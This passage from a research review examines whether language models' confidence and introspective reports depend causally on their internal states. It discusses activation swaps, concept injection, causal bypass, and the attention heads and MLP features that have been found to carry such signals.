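Model size could explain only part of the difference, though most of the positive results come from models with 27 billion parameters or more. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* reports the same main findings in Qwen 2.5 7B, but Theron found almost no error detection in a model of the same family and size. Phi-4, the largest of Theron's models, also had the flattest confidence, though it contributed only 66 errors.

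Timing and task probably matter more. The trivia models judged a complete answer when asked about it directly, while Theron's models had to rate each step in the middle of a solution. A wrong step in a math problem can also look exactly like a right one until its consequences appear. The two studies differ in both timing and task, so comparing them can't show which one matters. Asking Theron's models to judge each step in a separate run would help distinguish the effect of timing from that of the task.

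The choice of questions widens the gap further. Trivia questions vary greatly in difficulty, so a signal can separate right from wrong answers partly by tracking difficulty. Theron compared errors only within problems that each model sometimes solved, which removes much of that advantage. The strongest trivia results also come from probes on activations, while Theron used what the models wrote. Even on trivia, stated confidence predicted error detection much less well than the probe did.

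### The missing experiment on heads

No experiment has yet shown which attention heads carry the confidence signals that a model uses to abstain or revise. Steering the residual stream at the end of the prompt bypasses the heads that bring information there. Kumaran's design would suit a direct test, since the model's input includes a completed answer before the model either gives it to the user or withholds it.

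One could begin with pairs of runs on the same question, one with an answer the model rates highly and one with an answer it rates poorly. Path patching would identify heads that carry the difference from the tokens after the answer to the decision. On new questions, one would then mean-ablate those heads and refit the relation between abstention and confidence:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{abstain})}{1-P(\text{abstain})} = \beta_0 + \beta_C C$$

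with $C$ taken from the intact model. If the heads carry confidence, $\beta_C$ should move towards zero, because the model would abstain about as often on answers it is sure of as on those it doubts. If they only help write the token for abstaining, $\beta_0$ should change while $\beta_C$ stays roughly the same. Random sets of heads and swapped answer labels would again serve as controls.

The same heads could then be tested for their role in revising answers. If ablating them also made the model change fewer of its wrong answers, abstention and error correction would depend on a common signal.

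## What interventions can show about self-knowledge

Even if researchers found the heads that carry confidence to a model's decisions, they would still have to show that the model knows something about itself. Self-knowledge here means that a model's reports about its own states are accurate because they depend on those states. The argument from interventions to self-knowledge runs as follows:

1. An internal state varies with the chance that the model's answer is right.
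2. Changing that state changes the confidence the model reports.
3. The change is specific to confidence. It doesn't come from a change in content or style, or from a preference for the word "high".
4. In ordinary use, the report depends on that state by an internal route, and not on cues that any reader of the text could use.
5. The report therefore expresses self-knowledge.

### Changing a state that varies with correctness

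A state that varies with correctness may only track how hard a question is for every model. But the hidden states in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* also differed between right and wrong answers to the same question, so it is plausible that a model has a state that tracks whether its own answer is correct. This may be true only for some subjects, since the probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia did not carry over to math word problems.

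The best evidence for the second claim comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who swapped activations at the newline after an answer, because these activations came from natural runs rather than an artificial steering vector. The swapped vectors contain more than confidence, though, so the third claim needs separate tests.

### Ruling out other effects on the report

Suppose an intervention raises a model's answer to "How likely are you to be right, from 0 to 100?" from 50 to 80. It may only have made high numbers more likely. A simple check is to ask the model how likely it is to be wrong. If the intervention raised confidence, this rating should fall towards 20, but if it favours high numbers, the rating should rise.

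Yes-or-no reports need a similar check. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Godet, who steered Mistral-22B and asked whether it noticed anything. The steering made "yes" more likely, but it had about the same effect on questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

A state that usually accompanies confidence, such as familiarity with a name, is harder to rule out. Making a name seem more familiar could raise the "right" rating and lower the "wrong" rating, just as higher confidence would. A swap between two answers to the same question would answer this objection, but the newline swaps used different questions. Kumaran later found that stated confidence follows a model's readiness to commit to an answer, which also makes it less clear what the state represents.

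### Predicting errors from the outside

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, illustrate the problem of outside cues with the example of a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. Someone who speaks only English can predict her errors by recognising each language from its sound and checking a spreadsheet of how often she makes mistakes in it. A model could likewise predict its own errors by learning that answers on certain topics are often wrong, but anyone with the same record could make the same predictions.

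Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict whether an answer was right. They then repeated the training after replacing the answers with wrong options, while keeping the original labels. A model trained on these examples can learn which questions tend to be answered wrongly, but not how to check an answer. Such a model did about as well as a probe on an unmodified model, but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. Learning which questions are error-prone therefore explains much of the performance, but not all.

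The rest need not come from self-knowledge, because another model can also check an answer. After this training, Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B did. *Generalized Correctness Models* reports the same pattern in larger models. When the models could see the answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did.

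These comparisons mix a model's access to information with its ability to judge answers. A stronger model may judge an answer better than a weaker model even if the weaker one has privileged access, meaning information about the answer that it can use and an outside observer can't.

*Masked by Consensus* tests for privileged access by checking whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than another model's do. On full test sets, a model's own activations had little or no advantage over the best alternative. But the models' correctness matched on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions, so signs of success in one model also predicted success in the other.

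On factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations predicted its correctness about 5% better than the other model's activations did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They had no advantage on math. This is good evidence of some private information about factual recall, but the 5% may overstate how much there is. On these questions, one model's success means the other's failure, so any probe that relies on the other model's signs of its own success is penalised. The probes also show only that the information exists, and a model may not use it in its reports.

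Tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their correctness, have given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how one of them would behave if a prompt were changed. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when those came from stronger models. Some of this advantage may come from access to written reasoning, although the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, also showed it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also concludes that leading models have privileged access to their own policies (how they tend to respond).

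A model could have this kind of advantage just by running the same computation again. When asked how it would answer a question, it can start answering and report the result. An outside model can't do this as accurately, but the method requires no information about whether the answer is right.

### Labels that come from a model's own activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tried to test directly whether a model can access its own activations. They projected the model's activations for each sentence onto a chosen direction and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1. They then showed the model sentences with their labels and asked it to label a new sentence. Llama-3.1-8B labeled new sentences more accurately when it saw more examples, which they took as evidence that it can monitor its own activations.

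Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) challenged this interpretation in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. A simple classifier given only the input token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, predicted many of these labels at least as well as the model did. They also trained a probe on shuffled labels to get an arbitrary direction. The model's accuracy on labels from this direction fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. This second result is less decisive, because an arbitrary direction could be hard to learn from examples even for a model that can read its own activations.

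Their first result points to a general difficulty, which is that in principle one can always calculate a model's state from the text, because the text and the model's weights together determine every activation. Singh and colleagues mention a practical criterion from Song and colleagues, under which a model's report counts as privileged access only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Privileged access then depends partly on how much computation an outsider would need. The criterion still doesn't show whether the model's report draws on its internal state or infers that state from the text.

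### Reports that bypass the state

An intervention can separate the two routes. Let $s$ be the internal confidence state, $g(x)$ an estimate of correctness that anyone could make from the text $x$, and $r$ the confidence the model reports. Suppose that

$$r = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,g(x)$$

On ordinary questions, $s$ and $g(x)$ may nearly agree, in which case the report will match the state whatever $\alpha$ is. To find $\alpha$, researchers have to set $s$ to a value that doesn't depend on the text. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, raising $s$ from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the report by only 0.1. If $\alpha$ is 0, the report stays the same, even though it was accurate on every ordinary question. Researchers call this last case a causal bypass, because the report matches the state without depending on it.

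In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning often produces a causal bypass. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to report quantities such as the activation of a particular MLP neuron at a particular token. Its reports correlated strongly with the true values on new text. They then replaced the activation with another value while the model ran. For neurons in late layers, and at tokens other than the last, the correlation between the report and the new value was no better than chance. The correlation was as high as 0.86 for some neurons in the second layer. Reports of attention weights, and of features in Gemma-2-2B, also failed this test in late layers.

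Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by including such replacements in the training. The reports then followed the replaced values much more closely and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair may offset a replaced value before it reaches the report. A weak effect could therefore understate how much the report normally depends on the state.

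A model trained to state well-calibrated confidence could use the same kind of bypass and still pass every test of accuracy. The newline swaps in Gemma 3 27B are evidence that $\alpha$ is above zero in that model, because the donor's activations changed the rating while the text stayed fixed. They don't establish how much of the ordinary report takes this route. Corrections that use a probe can't reveal $\alpha$ in the original model either, because they add another route.

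### From an accurate report to self-knowledge

If the first four claims hold, the report meets the definition of self-knowledge used here. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires a second-order representation, meaning one that represents something about another of the model's representations. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a vector exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be accurate and depend on the state, but it wouldn't represent the state as its own. They also point out that nobody calls classifying the sentiment of a text introspection, even though it depends on hidden states.

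Unlike a sentiment report, a confidence report is about the model's own answer. But the model might evaluate that answer just as it would evaluate anyone else's. Researchers could test this by presenting the same answer as either the model's own or another person's, and comparing the heads and states that produce the two ratings. If the heads and states were the same, the rating would be better described as a judgement about the answer than as knowledge of the model's state. The rating could still be accurate and depend on an internal state, so the disagreement here is mostly about what counts as self-knowledge.

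### Planting a known concept

A model's report of its natural uncertainty is hard to check because nobody knows exactly what state the model is in. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a state themselves. Lindsey (2026) introduced this method, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "all caps", for example, he subtracted a model's activations on a control prompt from those on text in capital letters. He then added the vector to the residual stream, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

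At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In the "all caps" example, the model began its answer by reporting an injected thought, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own earlier words.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's answer as if the model had written it, and the model later called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. This task is closer to ordinary self-evaluation than detecting an injection is, because the model has to judge its own earlier output. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and that injection puts models in an unnatural setting.

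Lindsey's criteria for introspection require a model's report about its internal state to be accurate, to depend causally on that state, to do so by an internal route, and to draw on a representation of the state. The third criterion rules out a model that infers its state from its own output, but not one that relies on cues in the question. Lindsey didn't directly identify the representations that the fourth criterion requires, so the objection from Singh and colleagues remains.

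### A detection mechanism made of MLP features

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looked for the mechanism behind this awareness in Gemma 3 27B. It injected vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and used another language model to judge the free-form answers. In the main setting, the model detected about 39% of injections, with no false positives. Before instruction training, the model was no more likely to report an injection when there was one than when there wasn't, and its false positive rate was 42.3%.

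The experiments suggest that detection depends on MLP blocks. Mean-ablating the block in layer 45 lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component. The researchers also decomposed the MLP blocks into features and found a group that promotes the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many earlier features, which suppress this group. Restoring the "no" features to their normal activity during an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

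The researchers searched for important attention heads and found none. For each of the 50 heads with the highest attribution scores, they trained probes on the residual stream just before and just after the head added its output. The probes classified concepts by whether the model usually detected or usually missed them. Adding a head's output lowered probe accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on average. Ablating a whole attention layer also had little effect on detection.

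### Gate heads and router heads

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did find important heads, using a different task. Each prompt lists ten candidate tokens. The researchers inject a concept vector at one of them, or at none, and the model has to name the affected position or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so they don't need a judge to grade it.

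Zou and colleagues found two groups of heads by patching outputs at the last position of the prompt. The first group is 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, which affect whether the model names any position at all. The researchers searched for the best combination of heads by learning which ones to patch, once to increase these reports and once to suppress them. The two searches produced different but overlapping sets.

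The second group consists of one or two "router heads" in a later layer. When the researchers replaced a single head's output with its value from a run without an injection, accuracy dropped most if that head was a router head. Router heads attend to the token just after the injected one. When the researchers redirected this attention to another candidate, the model most often named that candidate instead.

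To separate the two roles, they started with a run without an injection. They took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at a different position.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right position named after an injection | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| "None" without an injection | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
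| Right position with a random vector (digit labels only) | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Combined patch: model names the router heads' position | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Combined patch: model names the gate heads' position | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

The combined patch is strong evidence that the router heads select the position, since Zou and colleagues did not use this outcome to choose either group of heads. The name "gate heads" is less well supported. They chose these heads because patching them changed the preference for a position over "none", so some of the heads may just help produce one kind of answer.

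Zou and colleagues take the failure of random vectors as evidence against a general detector of unusual activity. The comparison is not quite fair, because they kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best in a preliminary test but used every random vector. Vectors of equal length can also disturb later layers by very different amounts. A better control would use random vectors that change the model's output as much as the concept vectors do, and select the best of them in the same way.

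### Why the findings about heads differ

The difference in tasks explains part of the conflict. To name one of ten positions, the model has to move information from that position to the end of the prompt, and only attention heads can do this. In the experiments on Gemma 3 27B, the vector seems to be present at the position where the model begins its answer, so an MLP block there can respond to it directly.

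The injection depth also differs. Zou and colleagues injected vectors in one of the first four layers, so nearly all the heads came after the injection and could respond to it. Their search for gate heads in Gemma 3 12B covered layers 21 to 28 of 48. The same relative depth in the 27B model is roughly layers 27 to 36, which have already run when a vector is injected at layer 37. But an injection at layer 29 gave the same negative result for attention layers, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

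The different measures could explain much of the remaining difference in results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the effect of one attention layer at a time, while Zou and colleagues patched 32 heads together across several layers. If heads in different layers carry the same signal, removing one layer will have little effect. The probes on single heads would also miss this signal, because the residual stream already contains it when the next head adds its output.

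Zou and colleagues did not study MLP blocks, so both sets of results could be right. Heads might bring information about the injection to the end of the prompt, where MLP blocks turn it into an answer, as seems to happen for stated confidence. Running the ten-position task on Gemma 3 27B and intervening on groups of heads and MLP blocks in the same runs would test this.

### A planted concept or something unusual

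In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked about the injection in the next turn. Any information about the injection therefore had to reach the answer through attention heads. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a text explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

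The signal was much stronger in intermediate layers than in the model's answer. When the researchers converted the residual stream at each layer directly into token probabilities, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply. A model's reports may therefore understate what its activations contain.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked control questions. Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, and by up to 8.0 points on matters of taste. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", the change reached 25.8 points. In several conditions, the change on these questions was larger than on the question about injection. The vectors may make the model answer "yes" when it is already unsure, though they evidently don't make it answer "yes"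 to everything.

Singh and colleagues raise a different doubt, that models may detect only that something is unusual. They added prompts whose text pushes a model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often classified these cases as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly found that detection worked about as well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as a change to the model's weights. The models therefore seem to have little information about the kind of change, even when they notice one.

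### Masked introspection

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports a much more negative result. He takes an ordinary benchmark question, alters one part of the model's computation (the residual stream at one site, an attention head, or a feature), and asks whether anything changed. In matched "sham" runs, he asks the same question without altering anything.

In eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, the models' reports did not distinguish real changes from sham runs (AUROC 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs). The activations did contain the information, since a probe detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned for this task identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in a test with new vectors, so the method can detect accurate reports when a model gives them.

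The precision of the 0.5007 figure can be misleading, because a model that gives the same answer every time has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and pulls the overall figure towards 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was one such model. Its yes-or-no answer never varied, but its confidence in that answer was lower after a real change, with an AUROC of 0.647. For this model, the yes-or-no question was a poor measure of whether any information about the change reached the output.

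Zou and colleagues found accurate reports and Ferrara didn't, but both studied small models, so model size alone can't explain the difference. Zou and colleagues chose the layer, strength and concepts that gave the most accurate reports, and they asked where the change was. Ferrara's pooled figure covers a wider range of changes and depends on whether the model reports noticing any of them. The positive results show what some models can do under favourable conditions, while Ferrara's result is a better guide to what an arbitrary change will produce.

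### From planted concepts to uncertainty

Detecting a planted concept requires a model to identify something that doesn't belong. Uncertainty is a normal part of answering questions, so a model could report it accurately without a general ability to detect changes in its activations. Suppose a researcher replaces a high-confidence state with a low-confidence one from another answer to the same question. If the model then reports low confidence but also reports no change to its activations, it has failed to detect the intervention, yet its confidence report still follows its current state. Ferrara's negative result is therefore weak evidence against knowledge of uncertainty, and successful detection of "bread" or "all caps" is weak evidence for it.

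There are some signs that the two are related. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calculated the average difference between the concepts that Gemma usually detected and those it missed. This direction raised the logits of words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and lowered those of "confused" and "ambiguous". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections had large effects on questions that models find confusing, and Ferrara found that one model's confidence fell after a change. Injections may simply alter how sure a model is, which would make "yes" more likely on some questions without any separate detection. Researchers could check this by measuring token confidence on ordinary questions during the same injections.

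Tang and colleagues trained models to report neuron activations, then compared the attention heads that mattered for reporting planted and natural values. The two sets of heads overlapped, but reports of natural values depended on more heads. Ablating the heads most important for natural values impaired reports of planted values more than the reverse. If the same is true of confidence, planting a state will identify some of the heads that carry natural uncertainty but miss many others.
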